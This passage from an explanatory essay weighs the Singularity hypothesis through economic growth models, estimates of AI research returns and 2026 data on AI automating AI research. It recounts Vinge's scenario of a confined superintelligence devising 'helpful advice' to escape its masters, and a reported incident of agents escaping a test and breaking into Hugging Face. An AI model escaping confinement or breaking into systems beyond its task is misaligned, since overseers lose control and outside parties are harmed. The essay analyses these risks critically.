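Walsh expected AI to pass the human level within 30 or 40 years but doubted that a runaway would follow. He thinks supporters of the hypothesis confuse being good at a task with being able to get better at it. By 2016, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but those speech systems did nothing to improve deep learning, which people still had to do themselves. AI systems have since begun to help. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Walsh's distinction still matters, because an AI that is good at tuning code may be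 poor at inventing new methods of learning.

Walsh also sees no reason to treat the human level as a tipping point. Human intelligence is one point on a range that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and we may not be clever enough to design a machine that can start a runaway. This is a fair objection if the explosion is supposed to begin automatically at the human level. It is weaker against the growth model, where the feedback begins when AI does the research, whatever its general intelligence.

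Walsh's argument from computational complexity concerns how far a runaway could go. For some problems, the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that even exponentially better computers would help little, and for others no algorithm exists at all. Walsh concedes that AI mostly relies on shortcuts that work well enough in practice, although these have limits too. Nobody knows whether such limits lie just above human intelligence or far beyond it.

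### Thorstad's answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers used the example of Alan Turing to support his proportionality thesis. Thorstad rejects the example, partly because it comes from the very start of computing, while a runaway needs the thesis to hold for generation after generation. He also objects that it confuses intelligence with design ability. He says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing a computer. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything, so they are poor evidence that each generation of designers produces better designers. These objections seem right, and they remove most of Chalmers's evidence for the thesis, though they do not show that it is false.

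Bostrom's argument starts from a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom suggests several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Engineers who had simulated a brain could soon simplify the simulation, and an AI could absorb the whole Library of Congress or run on more hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would lead all the way to superintelligence. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, for example. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever software insight might be enough, but Thorstad thinks this restates the hypothesis.

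Bostrom gets infinite intelligence in 18 months only by assuming that recalcitrance, the effort needed to add the next unit of intelligence, halves each time a system's intelligence doubles. He supports this with Moore's law, arguing that if capacity doubles every 18 months while effort stays roughly constant, each unit must be getting easier to add. Thorstad replies that effort rose eighteen-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance has been increasing.

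That correction matters less than Thorstad suggests. Each *doubling* of chip capacity took more effort than the last, but Bostrom's formula uses the effort for each *unit* of capacity. Twenty-one doublings multiply capacity by about two million, so the effort per unit still fell more than 100,000-fold. Thorstad's stronger objection is that transistors are not units of intelligence. Bostrom's argument requires intelligence itself to have doubled every 18 months, and the history of chips does not show that.

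### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r for AI software by comparing two growth rates. If efficiency improves at a steady rate while research effort keeps growing, the extra effort must be just making up for the extra difficulty. In that case:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares its own estimate with earlier ones from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), and *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

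| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in several domains | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

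Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. The only central estimate below 1 comes from chess, which may be a poor guide to language models.

Tadepalli's figure depends heavily on the choice of data. He estimates that AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these growth factors, 0.92 by 0.86, gives an r of 1.07. The 0.92 combines four estimates. Tadepalli's preferred one tracks the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, but it relies on a small number of models over a short period. Used alone, it would raise r to about 1.36. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count the chips used for experiments as well as staff, and assume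 that research inputs tripled each year. Combined with Tadepalli's 0.92, that assumption would lower r to 0.84.

Thorstad's objection to the Turing example also applies here. The estimates of r are averages over a few past years or decades, and r could fall as the easy improvements run out.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

The growth model assumes that AI does all the research. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, considers a process in which some steps are hard to speed up. If one-tenth of the work gets no faster, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, even if the rest takes no time at all.

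The limit rises as the slow part shrinks, so if only a hundredth of the work stays at the old speed, the whole process could become up to a hundred times as fast. Tadepalli builds this into a model of AI research with two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much of that work a given stock of chips can do. A runaway requires both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the overall speed. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

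Tadepalli uses data on the length of the tasks AI can complete to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. The data come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. He calculates that each doubling of task length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. That gives capability a return of 3.45, and a runaway again requires a return above 1. Efficiency has a return of only 1.07, and the slower kind of progress limits the overall pace.

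Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and 49% of them produced a runaway. He warns that this figure is not the probability of a runaway. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced a runaway, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The capability estimate is less certain than it looks because it depends on the assumption that AI can do every task up to a certain length. AI might remain unable to do some short tasks, such as judging which of ten promising experiments is worth running. The human share would then stop shrinking, and the limit Thorstad describes would apply.

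The physical limits Thorstad cites mostly concern hardware. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across, denser circuits are harder to keep cool, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. But in a software runaway the stock of chips is fixed, so growth depends on how much more useful work better software can get out of them. Thorstad suggests that there may be little room left for improvement, since computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a very long time. Yet Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A field close to its limits would be unlikely to improve that quickly.

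### Do more AI researchers help without more chips?

AI research requires experiments, and experiments need chips. If research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research organisation Epoch AI, which wrote that if thinking and experiments do depend on each other in this way, a software-driven acceleration could last only until computing power ran short. Epoch knew of no good estimate of how strong the dependence is.

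Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. If σ is above 1, more AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and the condition for a runaway is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort. A software runaway would then require improvements to become *easier* to find over time. But in that case human researchers could produce a runaway without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

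They inferred σ from how companies' purchases changed with prices, using 27 observations of staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treat raw computing power as the input, σ is 2.58, well above the threshold. When they use the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

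The two versions disagree because they measure the price of computing differently. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing and a shrinking share on wages. One version uses the price of raw computing power, which fell sharply relative to wages. If computing could replace staff, companies would respond to that fall by shifting their spending this way. The other version uses the price of a single near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. By that measure, companies spent a larger share on computing even as it became more expensive, presumably because they could not do without it.

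The version with experiments represents the objection better, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing. This amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

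The more optimistic version has problems too. If raw computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not change σ, but it changes the answer completely. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way, σ fell to 0.89, which is below the threshold, yet they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check.

Laboratories may get around part of the bottleneck. They could learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, or stop making their models larger, so that better software would reduce the computing power each experiment needs. But some evidence suggests that progress depends on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. If new algorithms help only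 in ever larger training runs, a fixed stock of chips will eventually stop progress. However, researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year, and they might look for other kinds of algorithms if the supply stopped growing.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and eight other economists concluded from the data available in September 2026 that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration on their own, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

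They follow the loop around once. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. With chips and human staff held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if:

r × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

Capability here is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The choice of scale does not affect the answer. If each improvement earned twice as many points, each point would add half as much to research effort.

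For r, they use 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year. For the gain in capability, they use 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The gain in research effort is the number they lack, so they work out how large it would have to be:

1 × gain × 6.5 > 1, so gain > 0.15

The 4.5 index points that come from doubling efficiency therefore have to double research effort, which works out to about 15% per point.

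They compare two of Anthropic's Claude models to see whether AI is near this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%, and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

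The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from a survey of engineers' own impressions of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and engineering is only part of research. If the true gain were twofold, each point would be worth only about 4%.

Other changes would reverse the conclusion. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models, the threshold drops from 15% to about 8%, so 9% per point is enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and recent points may have added more. If the first 8 points added nothing to productivity and the last 8 produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have raised productivity by about 19%, which is above even the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a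 note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

One experiment suggests that the loop weakens quickly when a laboratory spends more on the same AI. Cunningham and three colleagues had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it fits a comparison in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which likens an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging fruit. A better model can find harder improvements, so progress might come in spurts, with each new model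 quickly finding the improvements it can and then stalling. Some kinds of improvement also run out permanently. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

Better data could narrow the disagreement considerably. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a runaway occurs in his model, more than all his other inputs combined. Cunningham and colleagues also list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the laboratories among the biggest unknowns. They are asking AI companies to publish the figures needed to calculate it, including the amount of computing used to train each model since 2024.

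## How far would the change spread, and could anyone foresee it?

A Singularity would require more than runaway improvement in AI software. The gains would also have to spread to technology in general and produce a society that nobody could have predicted.

### One slow step

Suppose a new technology takes ten years to develop. Nine of those years go on work that AI can do, such as design and calculation, and one goes on a safety trial. AI then starts doing its share 100 times faster. The nine years shrink to about 33 days, but the trial still takes a year, so the whole project takes about 1.09 years:

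speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

Although 90% of the work is now 100 times faster, the project is only about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times faster, the same limit that Thorstad applied to AI research.

A ninefold speed-up would still be enormous. Applied to all technology, it would fit a century of development into about eleven years. But it would happen only once, whereas runaway growth needs the pace to keep rising. Making the AI another ten times faster would raise the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9, because the trial already takes up 92% of the time. Halving the trial's length instead would raise it to 17. AI might manage that, for example by simulating patients so accurately that regulators accept a shorter trial. For technology in general to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep shortening or removing steps like this one.

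### When automation leads to runaway growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation that has run from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. In their model, the economy consists of many tasks, and people do each one until machines take it over.

The results depend mostly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between tasks. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit total output. Economists call these tasks weak links. To see how much σ matters, suppose machines take over 90% of tasks and produce x times as much of each, while the other 10% stay as they were. Total output is then multiplied by:

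(0.9 · x^ρ + 0.1)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

| σ | 90% of tasks grow 100-fold | 90% of tasks grow a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1 (the limiting case, x^0.9) | 63 | about 250,000 |
| Tasks fully interchangeable | 90 | about 900,000 |

The row for σ = 0.5 matches the results for the ten-year project. In the top row, making the machines another 10,000 times more productive adds almost nothing. Two people who agree on how capable AI will become could still have estimates of its economic effect that differ by a factor of 100,000.

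Aghion and colleagues think σ is probably below 1 because growth has not exploded. If σ were above 1 in research, machines could make up for a shortage of researchers, and ordinary investment would be enough to cause explosive growth, even without further automation.

A low σ also fits a pattern the economist William Baumol described in 1967. As farming and manufacturing became more productive, their goods became cheaper and their share of the economy fell, while services, where productivity rose slowly, took up a larger share. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the share of tasks automated approaches 100%. Growth still settles at a steady rate, and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive.

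Growth runs away in the model if machines take over every task. Suppose they make all the goods, including more machines. Output then grows at this rate:

growth rate = g + s·A − δ

Here A is the level of technology, g is how fast it improves, s is the share of output that people invest, and δ is how fast machines wear out. The growth rate rises because A keeps rising, but it can rise slowly. If technology improves by 2% a year, s·A takes about 35 years to double.

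Automating all of research has a much stronger effect. New ideas raise output, some of that output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. If existing knowledge also makes new ideas easier to find, output becomes infinite in a finite time, even if people still make all the goods. As in the earlier models, the infinity is not literal.

If σ is exactly 1, a runaway can happen before automation is complete. Automating half of the tasks in production and half in research can be enough, depending on how strongly ideas raise output. (The economist Philip Trammell found a mistake in the published proof and supplied a correct one.) If σ is below 1, a runaway requires machines to take over every essential task.

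### Would superintelligence be enough?

Many advocates of the Singularity hypothesis expect AI to become superintelligent first and transform everything else afterwards. Aghion and colleagues model this by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones. In their model, unlimited thinking produces only limited output as long as the economy also needs physical work, such as moving earth or generating electricity. Output grows explosively only if the superintelligence can keep making physical work more productive.

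A superintelligence might design better robots, factories and power stations, so we can't assume that physical work would stay as slow as it is now. But natural laws limit some improvements, however clever the designer. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power stations became only modestly more efficient. One reason is Carnot's theorem, which sets a maximum on the share of heat that any engine can turn into useful work.

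The growth in computing power did not make the economy grow faster. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. The American economy has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. This is good evidence that a huge improvement in one input can leave overall growth almost unchanged, but weaker evidence about AI and robots that could do everything people do, because people still had to do most tasks after computers arrived. Jones thinks it is "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

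Aghion and colleagues also describe a bottleneck caused by incentives. Suppose each invention has one stage that machines can do and one that still needs human researchers. If AI makes inventions follow one another almost immediately, each becomes obsolete before it can earn anything. Companies then have no reason to pay for the human stage, and innovation slows. Governments could pay for it instead, as they already do for much basic research, so this bottleneck seems less serious than a physical limit.

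### How long would the weak links last?

To estimate how quickly automation could remove the weak links, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts with the American economic record. It finds that most past growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as much.

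They then simulate the future in two ways. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, a rate that doubles the economy about every 28 years. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. In both simulations, automation produces more ideas, which produce more automation, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

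These dates are tentative. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks had been automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". The wide gap between the simulations is more informative than either date because it comes from assuming different speeds of automation.

Critics of the paper mostly attack that assumption. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on an investment blog, notes that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040. The post predicts at least 30%, mainly because its author expects automation to happen earlier. The economy would double about every six years at 13% and every two and a half years at 30%. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives the importance of weak links as the main reason the two camps disagree.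 Someone could accept the whole weak-link model and still expect a runaway if they think AI and robots will soon be able to do every task.

### More code, but not much more software

Software development is a good place to look for weak links, because programmers adopted AI early and GitHub, where they store and share code, records each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier.

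The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work on their own. Adopting all of them increased a developer's output of lines of code about 17-fold. Commits, which are recorded sets of code changes, rose by 180%. Yet the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, or packaged versions of the software, by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the human work that remains after AI has written the code, such as reviewing the changes and deciding what to release. They estimate σ between AI output and human effort at 0.25, the value in the top row of the table above. They warn that estimates from software may not apply elsewhere.

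The gains seem to shrink again once software reaches its users. Since mid-2025, more new apps have appeared across four large marketplaces, including the Apple and Google stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones, and we can't tell which from the data.

The 17-fold figure probably exaggerates the initial gain, because an AI agent may use fifty lines where a person would use ten. A count of releases can understate the gain, because one release may contain far more improvements than another. The study also excludes software that companies build for their own use. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its exact size. Better tools also seem to ease the bottleneck. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, compared with 30% for all the tools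 together, and a future AI that could review code reliably might raise them much more.

### Two jumps in two million years

Robin Hanson expects much faster economic growth than most economists do, and bases his forecast on history rather than on a model of tasks. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divides the human past into three eras of roughly exponential growth. During about two million years of hunting and gathering, the population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million, doubling about every 250,000 years. The doubling time fell to about 900 years once farming began, and to about 15 years after the Industrial Revolution.

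The move to farming therefore made growth some 250 times faster, and the move to industry made it 60 times faster. If a new era brought a jump of similar size, the new doubling time would be:

15 years / 60 = 3 months

15 years / 250 ≈ 3 weeks

Hanson's article gives "a week to a month", which does not follow from a 15-year doubling time. The blog post *Phase Shifts* may explain the difference. It reports that Hanson expected the industrial era to speed up until the economy doubled about every six years. Six years divided by 60 is about five weeks, and divided by 250 is about nine days.

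To cause such a jump, an innovation would have to improve almost everything at once. Hanson argues that even radical nanotechnology would not be enough, because it would cut the cost of equipment in manufacturing, which is less than a tenth of the American economy. Wages, by contrast, make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and machines that could replace workers could be built much faster than people can raise and educate a child. Hanson expects these machines to be computer copies of human brains, and they would not have to be cleverer than we are.

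Hanson also has an answer to the weak-link argument. He compares tasks to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea. For centuries the sea has gradually covered the shore, and people have moved to the tasks that were still dry. But if most of the remaining tasks need roughly human-level ability, they form a wide plateau, and a small further rise would flood nearly all of them together. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the shape of the landscape. A few tasks left above the water would hold back growth if they were essential, but not if they were luxuries such as elite hairdressing.

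Two transitions are a thin basis for a forecast. They give only two ratios, which differ by a factor of four, and no theory explains why a third should fall between them. Hanson admits that economists do not know precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution happened. His forecast has also changed a good deal. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave a new doubling time of between one month and four years. Hanson (2000) thought the record "weakly" suggested a doubling time of days. Another 1998 paper by Hanson, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used an investment model and put the change roughly 150 years away, unless some technology greatly raised the return on investment.

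Growth may have accelerated gradually rather than in two distinct jumps. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting in year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. A debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, considers the hypothesis that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output for most of history, which is the runaway case with φ = 2. But the acceleration did not last. The doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that has taken longer still. Past accelerations show that the economy can move to a much faster rate of growth, but they are a poor guide to when that might happen again or how fast the economy would then grow.

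### Can a mind predict a greater one?

Vernor Vinge thought people would be unable to foresee what came after the Singularity, however long it took to arrive. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he calls it the point where "our models must be discarded". He noticed the problem as a science-fiction writer. Writers of realistic stories used to place the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but when they tried to work out what technology would soon make possible, they met what he calls an opaque wall.

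The argument for the wall is the same as in the Deep Blue example, that a mind cannot model a greater one. Once greater minds produce most new technology, people can no longer predict technology or a society that depends on it.

Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. He does not think speed alone would make a mind so hard to predict. A dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching a single human insight. He believes we would be in the dog's position relative to a strongly superhuman mind.

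Chess also shows a limit of this argument. A beginner can't predict a strong program's moves but can be almost certain that the program will win. So it's possible to predict the outcome a greater mind will reach without predicting the steps it will take.

This works because the beginner knows that the program is trying to win, has to follow the rules, and has beaten many similar players. A beginner who did not know whether the program was trying to win, lose or arrange its pawns in a pattern could not predict the result. A superintelligence could not break the laws of physics, but we might be mistaken about what those laws allow. We would also have no track record to judge it by and, above all, we might not know what it was trying to do.

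If we knew a superintelligence's goal, we could reasonably expect it to succeed. If people asked it to end malaria and it really tried, we could expect malaria to disappear, but we could not say how, or what else would change along the way. Much of what people want to know about the future concerns these side effects.

Hutter takes a middle position. He expects society to become incomprehensible to present-day humans as the Singularity approaches, but adds that "some general aspects may be predictable". He imagines a society of minds running as software on computers, with ordinary humans watching from outside. For a time, the humans could record what the minds were doing and study it in slow motion, falling further behind as they did. Later they could measure only coarse physical properties, much as we can measure the temperature of a gas without following its molecules.

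Hutter argues that a very advanced society of software minds might look like random noise to an outsider. An efficient society would compress its information to save memory, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. Outsiders might therefore be unable to read the society's messages, but they could still see the effects, such as the arrival of a million tonnes of steel ordered in an encrypted message.

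Hutter also predicts that outsiders could watch safely from a distance if the society of software minds turned a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, but that if it turned more and more matter into computers, it would compete with humans for resources and win. As with the chess result, he predicts who would win but not how. The prediction depends on his assumption that the software minds would want more computing power.

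Hutter's examples suggest that the safest predictions about a superintelligent society come from physics, but that we learn little from them about what we most want to know. We could be sure that such a society would give off heat without knowing whether people would be alive, free or happy.

Weak links would make the future easier to foresee, at least for a while. If factories and laboratories took decades to change, people could watch what was happening and correct their forecasts each year, as they do now. Vinge, by contrast, wonders about the world "a month or two (or a day or two)" after superhuman intelligence appears. The strongest version of the claim that no one could foresee the future therefore assumes that change would spread quickly, as well as that superhuman minds would exist.

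### Can the unknown be promised to be good?

Some enthusiasts describe the Singularity as beyond human understanding and also promise that it will end disease, poverty and even death. These claims seem to conflict, because if nobody can foresee life after the Singularity, nobody can know whether it will be good or terrible.

An optimist could reply that the general direction is foreseeable even if the details are not, just as a beginner can foresee the result of a chess game against a much stronger player. This reply is consistent, but it abandons the strong claim about unforeseeability. The optimist also needs a reason to think that a superintelligence would want what is good for us, or that people could make it do what they want. Greater ability does not supply that reason, since in the chess example the beginner's most confident prediction is a loss to the stronger player.

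Vinge faces a similar difficulty, because he calls the Singularity unknowable but predicts that the human era will end shortly after the creation of superhuman intelligence. He imagines that people could build obedience into such a mind and live in a world "filled with benevolent gods". He calls this a wonderful dream but doubts that it would come true, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals. He says the world after the Singularity could be "pretty bad", and lists human extinction as one possibility. He can make these judgements about likely dangers only because the future after the Singularity is partly foreseeable.

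### Why the hypothesis counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a danger so serious that it deserves attention even if it is unlikely. The link to the Singularity hypothesis goes back to I. J. Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. If the machine is not docile, it is dangerous because of the ability that makes it useful.

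Good's condition requires the machine to be docile enough to explain how to control it, but people could rely on the explanation only if they already had reason to trust the machine. The condition also has to hold for each new generation, because every machine designs the next. If each generation independently had a 99% chance of being as docile as the last, the chance that the first 49 generations were all docile would be only about 61%. The chances may not be independent, since a docile machine might become better at making its successors safe, but a long series still gives small mistakes many chances to occur.

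Vinge quotes Good's passage and says that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". He argues that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also thinks people could not keep it locked up. He asks readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. For a machine in that position, a ten-minute wait for a reply would feel like 19 years. In that time, it could work out some "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

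This argument holds only if the machine has the goal of escaping and its advice would be enough to free it. A machine without that goal would not spend those 19 years planning, and its owners could refuse any advice they did not understand. But they would then give up much of what they built it for, because they are less likely to be able to check its more useful advice.

A runaway would make mistakes harder to correct. With most technologies, people notice a fault, stop using the product and fix it. They might be able to do the same with AI if it improved over decades, but if it went from human level to far beyond within months, they might not notice a fault until they could no longer stop the AI. If the result was human extinction, the mistake could never be corrected, so even someone who thinks a runaway improbable can consider it worth preparing for.

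Some of the danger could arrive well before any runaway. Jones argues that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up its risks. Developing a drug requires every step to succeed, whereas an attacker can bring down a whole system by damaging a single link. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might do little for economic growth, but somebody could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Attackers have weak links of their own, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection, and defenders can use AI too. Even so, slow economic growth would not guarantee that AI was safe.

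## What do the measurements of 2026 show?

A cascade is under way in AI if AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress speeds up as a result. Rapid progress alone is not enough. In late November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A proof like that shows how capable AI has become, but it doesn't speed up the development of the next AI.

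In August 2026, after several technology executives had announced that the Singularity had begun, the South African news site TechCentral asked two local experts whether they agreed. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at Bridge Capital, said the real test was recursive self-improvement. He thought AI was passing it, because "the next version of Claude will be designed and written by … Claude". Benjamin Rosman, a professor of computer science at the University of the Witwatersrand, accepted that test and said it would be an important step if AI began "materially accelerating the creation of better AI", but he would not confidently say that the Singularity had arrived.

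Rosman was right to hold back, because Sidley's main evidence was a prediction about a future model. Sidley also cited an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that people can lose control of AI agents, which is serious, but those agents were trying to score well on a test that people had set them, and they did not build a successor.

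To apply the test, we need to know how much of the research AI does, whether progress has sped up, and whether AI is the reason. A company could hand most of its research to AI and progress no faster because its staff still had to check everything. It could also progress faster simply because it bought more chips. And AI might speed up progress only once, which would not be a runaway.

### How much of the research does AI do?

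The most detailed figures come from the prototype R&D Automation Index that Anthropic published in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

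Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's own models rated the work from Slack messages and other records. If Claude tends to overrate its contributions, the 26% is too high, although a constant bias could hardly explain such a steep rise.

The index measures who does the work, not how much time AI saves. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude instead led none of the work but helped people do 90% of it 1.8 times as fast, research would go about 1.7 times as fast. So AI could speed up research a good deal while people still led most of it, and a rise in the share that AI leads need not bring a similar rise in speed.

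The same caution applies to computer code. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But designing a new model also means choosing its architecture and training data and working out how to evaluate it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. Similarly, on GitHub, a huge increase in code led to a much smaller increase in finished software.

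OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities. In November, according to *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. Both announcements are about what a system can do, so neither shows whether OpenAI's models are improving faster.

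Research done by AI also has to be good enough to use, and the evidence on this is mixed. In one early demonstration, an automated system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a harder task. They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of other answers to their own questions. Still, the results suggest that AI became good at carrying out experiments before it became good at deciding which experiments would make a convincing study.

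### Longer tasks and higher scores

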